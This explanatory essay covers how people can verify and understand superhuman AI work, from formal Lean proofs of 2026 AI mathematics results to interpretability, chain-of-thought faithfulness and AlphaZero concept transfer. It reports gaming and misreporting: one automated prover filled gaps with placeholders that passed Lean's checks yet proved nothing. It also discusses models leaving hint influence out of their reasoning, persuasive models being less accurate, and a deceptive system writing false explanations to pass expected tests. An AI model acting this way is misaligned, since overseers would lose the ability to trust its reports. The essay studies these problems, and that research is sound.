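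Countries with five neighbours are much harder to deal with, because the neighbours may use all four colours. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. They then used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to show that it could contain none. The strategy is easy to follow, but there are too many cases for a person to check by hand.

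In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof should be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can look it over and see that it is right. He imagined Martians who have a brilliant mathematician called Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, but later begins to announce results, saying that the proof is too long to include and he has checked it himself. The Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a reason to believe a theorem. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer has the same logical form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers. He didn't doubt the four-colour theorem, but he concluded that accepting it brought something like experimental evidence into mathematics.

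Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied in 1980 that being able to survey a proof helps people check it but isn't part of what makes it a proof. He seems right about checking. Later mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier had a computer verify the whole argument, including the part people had done by hand. This answered most doubts about whether the proof was correct. But someone who wanted to know why four colours suffice would still find hundreds of cases rather than a single reason.

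### What a proof assistant certifies

Gonthier used a *proof assistant*, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean is now the most popular one among mathematicians. A person or an AI writes out the definitions, the statement and every step of the proof. A small central program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People can examine the kernel, so they don't have to understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

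Lean certifies that a formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the file, but not that the statement is the one anyone had in mind. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians have tried to prove it for centuries. If someone accidentally defined "prime" to include every odd number, the proof would be trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly accept that proof, but the theorem would no longer be about primes. Readers also have to check that the file has no unjustified axioms or gaps in the proof.

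In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to formalise this result in Lean. One automated system lacked the number theory it needed and filled the gap with placeholders that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. Another team finished a formal proof by assuming the two deepest results it relies on.

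A certificate may also belong to a different proof from the one people are reading. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and published a paper and a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two proofs. If so, someone who studied the paper could understand an argument that no computer has checked.

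### The mathematics of 2026

At the start of 2026, mainly human experts checked AI mathematics. In February, several AI systems attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the systems together had solved about eight of the problems, but had also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Crucial mistakes could be hard to find because they might be deep inside a tedious calculation.

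The Erdős result in May was a better case. According to Park, nine mathematicians published a companion paper the same day, which verified the argument and put it into terms other mathematicians could use. They first had to discuss, simplify and improve it. The proof used ideas from a distant part of number theory, but people had developed those ideas and others knew them.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete Lean proofs were provided for about 156 of the problems (42 per cent). As of 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

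OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the large share without Lean proofs, which was still more than half in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

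Very few people could say they understood the new proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent Lean user, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant and only one formally verified. One mathematician told a colleague that if he had received one paper as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin", according to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

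*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the most detailed account of trying to read such a proof. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on the unique games conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than known methods do is extremely hard. The OpenAI proof had a Lean certificate, but Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, gathered the claims she needed, which were scattered through the paper. She called the central construction "alien craziness", but thought that a proof using a more natural construction might exist.

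Her reaction isn't evidence of a concept that no human could understand. She had been reading for less than a day, and many of her complaints were about bad writing. She also expected to learn a lot from "the aliens".

Later results showed the same gap. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical foundation. The announcement was so brief that Peter Woit complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that he couldn't tell exactly what the company was claiming. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November, five physicists chosen by OpenAI declared that its Lean code matched the problem. The code is about a million lines long. There is also a 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical language, then still unpublished,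 which the physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand". It builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced in November that he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Reports conflict on whether the proof, which is written in Lean, has been verified. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) describes it as still under assessment, though some members of the Lean community are fully confident that it is correct, while 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) cites a newspaper report that researchers had already verified it. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures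 that people built.

Both of these proofs seem to extend human ideas, which makes it more likely that people will eventually understand them, though it might take years. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that one of the October results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, removed technical difficulties from his research. By late November, he still didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. He can state the theorem and see how it would help him, but he can't explain why it is true.

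### Whether mathematicians still need to understand

Park wrote in July, before most of these results, that understanding is a capacity rather than a product like a proof. People acquire it over years of training with others who have it, and can't get it from an archive of proofs, just as nobody could learn heart surgery only by watching videos. Mathematicians could build on the Erdős result because there were already people able to simplify and explain it. Park concludes that each new machine proof makes those people more valuable, and that the United States is making a strategic error by cutting the funding and university places needed to train them.

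He also argues that formal verification uses human expertise and can't replace it, since people wrote Lean's libraries and have to notice when a formal statement is wrong. Part of this argument is now weaker. His evidence was that the libraries lacked the mathematics needed for the Erdős result, but OpenAI has since produced a million lines of Lean for Yang–Mills. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that its Navier–Stokes solution took 88 hours to find and another 17 to formalise and verify. Machines can apparently do much of the translation, but people still have to decide whether the formal result matches what they meant, as they did with Yang–Mills.

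One could reply to Park that mathematicians might leave the rest to machines as well. Aaronson raises this possibility, writing that people could use the ideas in all 372 results to do new things if they understood them, unless they were happy to let AI models do the understanding and applying too. That might be enough for someone who wants only faster algorithms, but it wouldn't satisfy Caraiani, who says that mathematics has never been only about proving results, and that it matters to know why something is true.

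Some people have begun to organise efforts to understand what AI produces. In October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long certain problems must take to solve. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a group including two of the people who proposed it in 1999 will verify the proof and explain it.

### What Go players learned from machines

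Mathematicians have had only months to study these proofs, but Go players have had years to learn from superhuman programs. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In 2023, Minkyu Shin, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues published a study of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used the Go program KataGo to compare the player's estimated chance of winning after it with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. If the player's move left a 46 per cent chance and KataGo's would have left 50, the player had given up four percentage points.

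By this measure, the quality of play had changed little for decades but rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed earlier and more often from sequences in previous games. Before 2016, such novel moves were not associated with better play in the way they were afterwards. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

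Copying could explain some of this. Players can memorise a program's favourite openings, and a measure based on KataGo's evaluations favours anyone who plays like KataGo. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied about 750,000 professional moves and found that play improved most early in the game, where memorised moves are most useful. According to the writer Henrik Karlsson, Shin and colleagues estimated that only about 40 per cent of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from the AI. The rest came from moves that differed from the program's, which suggests that players had learned something they could apply in new positions.

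There was also no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so other changes in training may have contributed. KataGo's evaluations aren't perfect either, as the ring-shaped groups showed, though professionals rarely play into such positions.

An earlier study by Shin and two other colleagues, of 1.3 million moves, bears more directly on how people learn from a machine's output. AlphaGo's games were available from 2016, but players improved only after they could use programs that also displayed estimated chances of winning and the continuations they had searched. These displays seem to have taught players much more than the moves alone. They do not fully explain how the program works, but they let a player try a different move and see how the program would respond.

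### Plans and policies

Go players could test what they had learned in their next game. Suppose instead that a superintelligence recommended a 30-year plan for a country's pensions. Accountants could check the arithmetic, and lawyers the legality. But the plan's success would depend on birth rates, wages and how future voters behave, which nobody could be sure about until the 30 years had passed. Even then, people would see only this plan's results and would have to guess what another plan would have done.

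There is also no exact statement of what a good pension system is, so neither Lean nor an interactive proof could certify the recommendation. Park proposes requiring AI systems that do consequential reasoning to put their most important claims into a form a machine can check. He admits that a valid proof could still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. People disagree about pensions mostly at the level of premises.

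A track record helps less in judging long-term plans than in judging chess moves. A program can play a million games quickly, but no system will have completed many 30-year plans. Governments can test some policies on a small scale, for instance by first introducing them in randomly chosen districts. Such trials are a real check, but they are slow and expensive, and they work best for policies that have quick effects and are easy to reverse.

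In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed extending interactive proofs to questions like these. Two AI systems would argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. If one made a long argument, the other would pick out its weakest step, and they would argue about that step until they reached a point simple enough for the judge to settle. In an idealised mathematical version, where both systems play perfectly and the judge rules correctly on the last point, a judge with limited computing power can get the right answer to any question that Shamir's result covers. With a pension plan, the dispute might come down to a forecast that no judge could check, and the more persuasive debater could win.

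### Feeling convinced

In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study measured persuasion, not understanding, so it doesn't show that the systems misled anyone, and some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. But if a machine can convince people more reliably than the best human persuaders, being convinced by it is weaker evidence that it is right.

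An earlier experiment that Hackenburg helped to lead gives a stronger reason for caution. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to language models about political issues. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The most persuasive models offered a great deal of information, which could easily make someone think they had learned a lot.

People misjudge their understanding even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated themselves lower after trying to write out how the devices work. A test can therefore reveal more than a person's own sense of understanding. Someone convinced by the pension plan could test herself by working out what would happen to it if people lived five years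 longer than it allows for. Getting this right without help would show that she understood the machine's explanation, but it might take 30 years to find out whether the explanation was true.

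## Understanding how it thinks

Even if the pension plan succeeded and everyone could see why, they might not know how the machine had arrived at it. One system might have worked out the effects of an ageing population, while another had adapted an old plan from its training data. Both could recommend the same plan, but the second system would be a poor guide if circumstances changed. To tell them apart, someone would have to examine their internal processes. Researchers call the study of such processes in artificial neural networks *interpretability*.

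### Finding, tracing and altering

Each layer of a network represents the input as a long list of numbers, but a single number rarely stands for anything recognisable. The network can represent far more properties than the list has numbers, because it can use a different combination of numbers for each property. Researchers therefore start by looking for these combinations, which they call features.

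One tool is the *probe*, a small statistical model trained to predict some property from the network's internal numbers. McGrath and colleagues used probes to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero. A probe can find only what someone thought to look for, but a *sparse autoencoder* needs no list of concepts in advance. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and is trained to rebuild each list of numbers by adding up just a few of them. People then examine what each pattern responds to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this method assumes that features add together and that only a few are active at once. The dictionary may therefore miss an idea that the network stores in some other way.

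A probe may also find information that the network never uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore adopt three conditions, from Jacqueline Harding, for saying that a pattern represents a property:

- The pattern carries information about the property.
- The network uses that information, so it does worse at its task if researchers remove it.
- Researchers can cause a mistake by inserting the pattern where the property is absent, so that the network responds as if it were present.

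The Anthropic researchers who traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku ran a test of this kind in 2025. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. It might have memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps. Their graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento, so the pattern did represent the state. The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut too.

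### The right answers by the wrong steps

An account of a neural network is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness also requires it to match the steps the network takes to reach those outputs. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, the account must imply the network's internal values at each layer, and it is faithful to the extent that these match the real values over a stated range of inputs.

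Networks that do clock arithmetic show why the difference matters. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network added two numbers and kept the remainder after dividing by 113, much as a clock keeps the remainder after dividing by 12. It had placed the numbers around circles and combined their angles. On an ordinary clock, 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock. That is the right time seven hours after eight. The network could combine angles by multiplying and subtracting, because

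$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that other small networks solved the same problem by using the point halfway between the two positions. For 8 and 7 it lies in the direction of 225°, and doubling that gives 450° again. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 2 and 8, because the halfway point is the centre of the clock and has no direction. The networks got round this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Someone who thought that such a network combined angles directly would predict its answers correctly but be wrong about its steps. One clue was that the network favoured the right answer more strongly for some distances between the two numbers than for others.

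No school teaches either method, but people can understand both. This is good evidence that unfamiliar cognition can be comprehensible, although each network was tiny and had only one task.

For larger networks, researchers have to decide how precise an account they need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. An engineer who wants to guarantee that a system will never do something needs a more exact account than one who wants to steer it roughly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that understanding the network may not be enough to understand the whole system. The system may also include search tools, stored notes or other networks, and a feature in the network may just point to something that happens elsewhere. It might be impossible to explain a collective superintelligence by studying one of its members,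 just as nobody can explain the shape of a flock by studying one bird.

### How much researchers can read

The Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they saw only part of the computation, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. The graphs describe a substitute model, in which recognisable features replace some of the network's own parts. A substitute the researchers built for a smaller network chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. To make a graph match the real model on a particular prompt, they had to add correction terms that nobody could interpret.

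In March 2025, however, a team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data, and decided to do less work on them. A method that produces features people recognise may not be the best way to find out what they need to know.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues described a different way to read a network in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function would change if each input changed slightly. They measured how much a pattern inside the model affects what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. The lens identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not the model goes on to mention them (quoted in MindBlog's *Do Language Models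 Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026).

These concepts occupy a small part of the model's activity that Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. Once "France" is active there, for example, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude could still hold an ordinary conversation, but it lost its more advanced abilities. This suggests that the model uses these representations, and it is stronger evidence than a correlation would be.

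The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human brain, in which a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is an invited commentary by two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory. They had discussed the work with one of its authors over several rounds, and the researchers had revised their report partly in response. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

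The lens lets researchers read some of a model's reasoning in words without reconstructing a whole graph. But most of what the model does, including producing grammatical sentences and recalling simple facts, doesn't depend on the J-space. Because the lens describes a pattern by its effects on the model's output, it probably works best for concepts that have a word. A concept with no word might show up as a jumble of loosely related words, or not at all.

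### What a model writes about its own thinking

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may not show how they think, because it is itself an output and can leave out what determined the answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor had suggested a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

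Following a hint takes little work, though, so a model doesn't need to write anything about it. On a long problem, it may need the text as a person needs scratch paper. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models have trouble hiding their reasoning when a task is hard enough that they have to write it down. Researchers can check whether a model depends on its text by inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, did this in 2023 and found that the answer often depended on the text in some tasks and hardly ever in others. On most tasks, the larger models relied on it less. In September 2026, OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less reliable evidence of how it thinks.

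In another test, from 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. At best, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This is too unreliable to depend on, but it suggests that a model's reports about itself can sometimes draw on what is happening inside it.

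### Whether stronger networks are harder to read

Chris Olah, who pioneered much of this research and later co-founded Anthropic, conjectured that networks would become easier to understand as they improved and then harder again. According to Evan Hubinger's 2019 account of Olah's view, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat stronger ones are confusing because their concepts are only half formed. He expected models to develop clearer concepts that people share as they approached human ability, and increasingly alien concepts beyond that point.

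AlphaZero offers some evidence about the last stage, since it was far stronger at chess than any human. McGrath and colleagues could still predict many human concepts from its internal numbers, although it had never seen a human game and its training did not reward human-like play. Becoming superhuman at chess had therefore not made it unreadable. But most of their work looked for concepts that people already had, so it could not show how much of the network's thinking used other concepts.

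The evidence from vision networks gives little support to the hopeful part of the conjecture. In 2023, Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel showed people pictures that strongly activated one unit of a network, and asked them which of two new pictures would do the same. Across nine networks, neither larger size nor more training data made the task easier. None of the modern networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014. The networks that Linsley and colleagues studied became more like primates and then less like them as accuracy rose. That fits the shape of Olah's curve, but a network that resembles a brain isn't necessarily easy to interpret.

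None of this settles whether Olah was right. Image recognition is a narrow skill, and a network can be superhuman at it while lacking most human concepts. Researchers' tools have improved along with the networks, so a newer network could look easier to read just because researchers used a better method to examine it.

### Alien concepts and Explanatory Optimism

Olah's last stage raises the question of what would make a concept alien, and not merely new. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write $C_M$ for the set of concepts a machine understands and $C_H$ for those a human interpreter understands. The machine's unfamiliar concepts are the ones in $C_M$ but not in $C_H$:

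$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H.$$

$C_A$ contains the *alien concepts*, which affect the machine's computation but people could never understand, even with good explanations. Many unfamiliar concepts may not be alien. Until 2023, for instance, nobody knew that a network could do clock arithmetic by finding halfway points, but anyone who has used a clock can follow the method.

If alien concepts did much of the work in a network, interpretability would be of limited use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that they don't the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, and state it in two forms:

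- The strong principle is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains implicit explanatory knowledge within some "explanatory complexity class".
- The weak principle is that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of such an intelligence.

"Understand" here means understand given plenty of time, concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. An explanatory complexity class is supposed to group minds that can explain one another, as Deutsch thinks all people and thinking machines can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave defining these classes to future work. They also don't settle how to measure "most", though they suggest using the share of the variation in a network's behaviour that an explanation accounts for.

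They offer both principles as conjectures and give no arguments for their truth. They do argue that interpretability depends on at least the weak one, because if it were false, researchers trying to explain these systems would reach a barrier they couldn't get past. But this dependence isn't evidence that the principle is true.

Even the strong principle would guarantee only that people could understand an explanation, not that anyone would find it in time to use it. The weak principle allows exceptions, which might be important despite being rare. A system could behave understandably on nearly every ordinary day and rely on an alien concept only in a crisis, which would barely affect an average over all its behaviour.

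It would also be very hard to identify an alien concept. Researchers who failed to understand a feature might have missed part of the pattern, chosen a bad way to represent it, or not had enough time. They can, however, disprove a claim that a concept is alien by teaching the concept to someone.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best-known attempt to do this is the experiment in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, which began with concepts hidden inside AlphaZero. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues published the journal version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be passed on to help another person or machine with a task.

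The researchers first looked for signs that AlphaZero had anything new to teach. They fed the network 17,184 positions from its own games, as well as positions from grandmasters' games. They counted how many independent directions the network's internal numbers varied in, as a rough substitute for the number of concepts. In one of the later layers, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In another, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The differences are only about 3 to 5 per cent, but they suggested where to look for concepts AlphaZero could teach.

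To extract a concept, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with one that it had considered and rejected. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's internal numbers after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the numbers after $t$ moves of the rejected line. They looked for a list of weights $v$ such that

$$v^\top z_t^+ > v^\top z_t^- \quad\text{for every } t,$$

while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible, which makes most of them zero. For example, if the numbers were (3, 1, 5) on the preferred line and (3, 2, 1) on the rejected one, the weights (0, 0, 1) would give 5 against 1. Many other weights would fit a single pair, so the researchers added more rejected lines that branched off at later moves. They also reversed the inequality to find plans that work by preventing something.

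Many of the resulting lists were useless or represented familiar ideas, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter was teachability.

1. For each candidate, they found chess positions, called prototypes, in which the same weights separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one.
2. They chose as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the best moves in those positions.
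3. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on others.
4. They compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

The students learned much more from the prototypes than from random positions. Brief training on a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

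The second filter was novelty. The researchers had already concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then tried to rebuild each $v$ from $k$ patterns taken from human games, $u_i^h$, and from the same number taken from AlphaZero's games, $u_i^a$. The novelty score was the difference between the two errors:

$$\min_\beta \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_\gamma \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert^2.$$

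A positive score means that AlphaZero's patterns describe the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would have passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders, then took part. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

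| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later for a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards, and he called one of the ideas useful but "not natural".

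All four players improved, but the study was small. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because if the gains are whole numbers that add up to 11 puzzles, this split gives a standard error of at least about 0.3. The improvement may well be real, but it is less certain than the reported error implies.

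The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero moves, as some of the machine students had. The players might therefore have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues, who call the result a proof of concept, acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less likely to need the reminder.

The filters kept only concepts that one machine could teach another, so the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The discarded candidates aren't evidence of alien concepts, because many were probably familiar or useless. The experiment does suggest that a superhuman system contained at least some ideas that were new to the best human players and that those players could learn.

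The players also learned something about chess, but not necessarily how AlphaZero thinks, since they might have reached the new moves by their own reasoning. Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for a concept have in common for AlphaZero. The grandmasters could apply some of the ideas to new positions, which is part of grasping them, before anyone could describe them.

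### New words for machine concepts

People may need names for ideas like these in order to discuss them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent words for machine concepts and for human concepts they want to teach machines. Chess players already do this among themselves when they say "fork" to mean that one piece attacks two others at once, so they don't have to describe the arrangement every time.

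A good word also sets a useful level of detail. Nobody has a word for the exact position of every chair around a table, because they would rarely use it, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. A new word can guard against wishful thinking too. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a label like "sentiment$_M$", to remind readers that the machine's concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has examined.

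Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe anything with the words they have, but compare this to having to describe a house whenever you want to mention one. Someone who has the word can also combine it with others, as in "houseboat". They answer the objection that a complete map of a network would make new words unnecessary by pointing out that neuroscientists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still don't understand it in any meaningful way.

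They tried out the idea on Gemma, a Google language model. A language model stores a list of numbers for every word it knows. They added a word $w$ with its own list, $E_w$, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Each training example contained a prompt $x$ that used the word, a response to prefer, $y_c$, and one to avoid, $y_r$. Training adjusted only the new list:

$$\min_{E_w} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right].$$

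The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is smaller when the model favours $y_c$ over $y_r$. Gemma learned a human idea of variety through one new word. When prompted to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always gave 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a number chosen at random. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more.

Another word conveyed a concept in the opposite direction, from the machine to people. Gemma wrote several responses to each request and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in Gemma's sense, it wrote one in rich, enthusiastic language, but when they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the word reflected at least some of its preferences. The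 effect was small, though. Over 50 responses of each kind, Gemma gave the "extremely" good ones an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not" good ones 3.2.

The word lets people refer to Gemma's concept of a good answer, but they still have to infer that concept from examples. In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to define the new words. One model described a word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such a definition, the researchers put it in the prompt and measured whether it produced the same behaviour as the word.

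Some definitions passed this test because they contained what the researchers call *machine-only synonyms*, words that people see as unrelated but that affect a model in much the same way. Such a definition is useful for controlling the model but explains nothing to a human reader.

### Letting AI systems do the explaining

People can't examine large networks feature by feature. In 2024, Anthropic extracted about 34 million features from a single model. At one minute per feature and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 280 years to look at them all. An AI system could read them much faster and might notice patterns that no person would.

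In 2023, OpenAI used its model GPT-4 to describe what each neuron (a single unit) in an older model, GPT-2 XL, responded to. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common. It then used only the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to other passages, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the neuron's actual responses. Only just over 1,000 of the roughly 300,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

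Jing Huang and colleagues examined these descriptions later that year and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates. They also found little evidence that the neurons played the causal role the descriptions suggested. A high-scoring description can predict many of a neuron's responses and still be wrong about what the network uses that neuron for.

Better models will probably write better descriptions, but somebody still has to check each one. A second AI system could do this quickly, but it might make the same mistakes as the first, especially if both learned from the same data. It might also accept wording that AI systems treat as equivalent but that means nothing to people. And a deceptive system could write a convincing but false explanation to conceal something about another system.

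An AI's explanation can be easier to check than to find. If the AI claims that a feature represents Texas, engineers can swap that feature for another and see whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. They don't need to know how the AI found the feature. They should choose their tests after they have the explanation, just as the verifier in the map-colouring proof picks a border only after the prover has fixed the colours. Otherwise the AI could prepare an explanation that worked only for the tests it expected.

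The comparison with a proof has limits. The verifier can calculate how likely a cheating prover is to escape detection, but nobody has a similar figure for explanations of a network, because the network may behave differently on inputs that no one has tried. Engineers can also run every test and still not understand the explanation. To find out whether an explanation helps people, someone would have to test whether those who have seen it predict the network's behaviour in new cases better than those who haven't.
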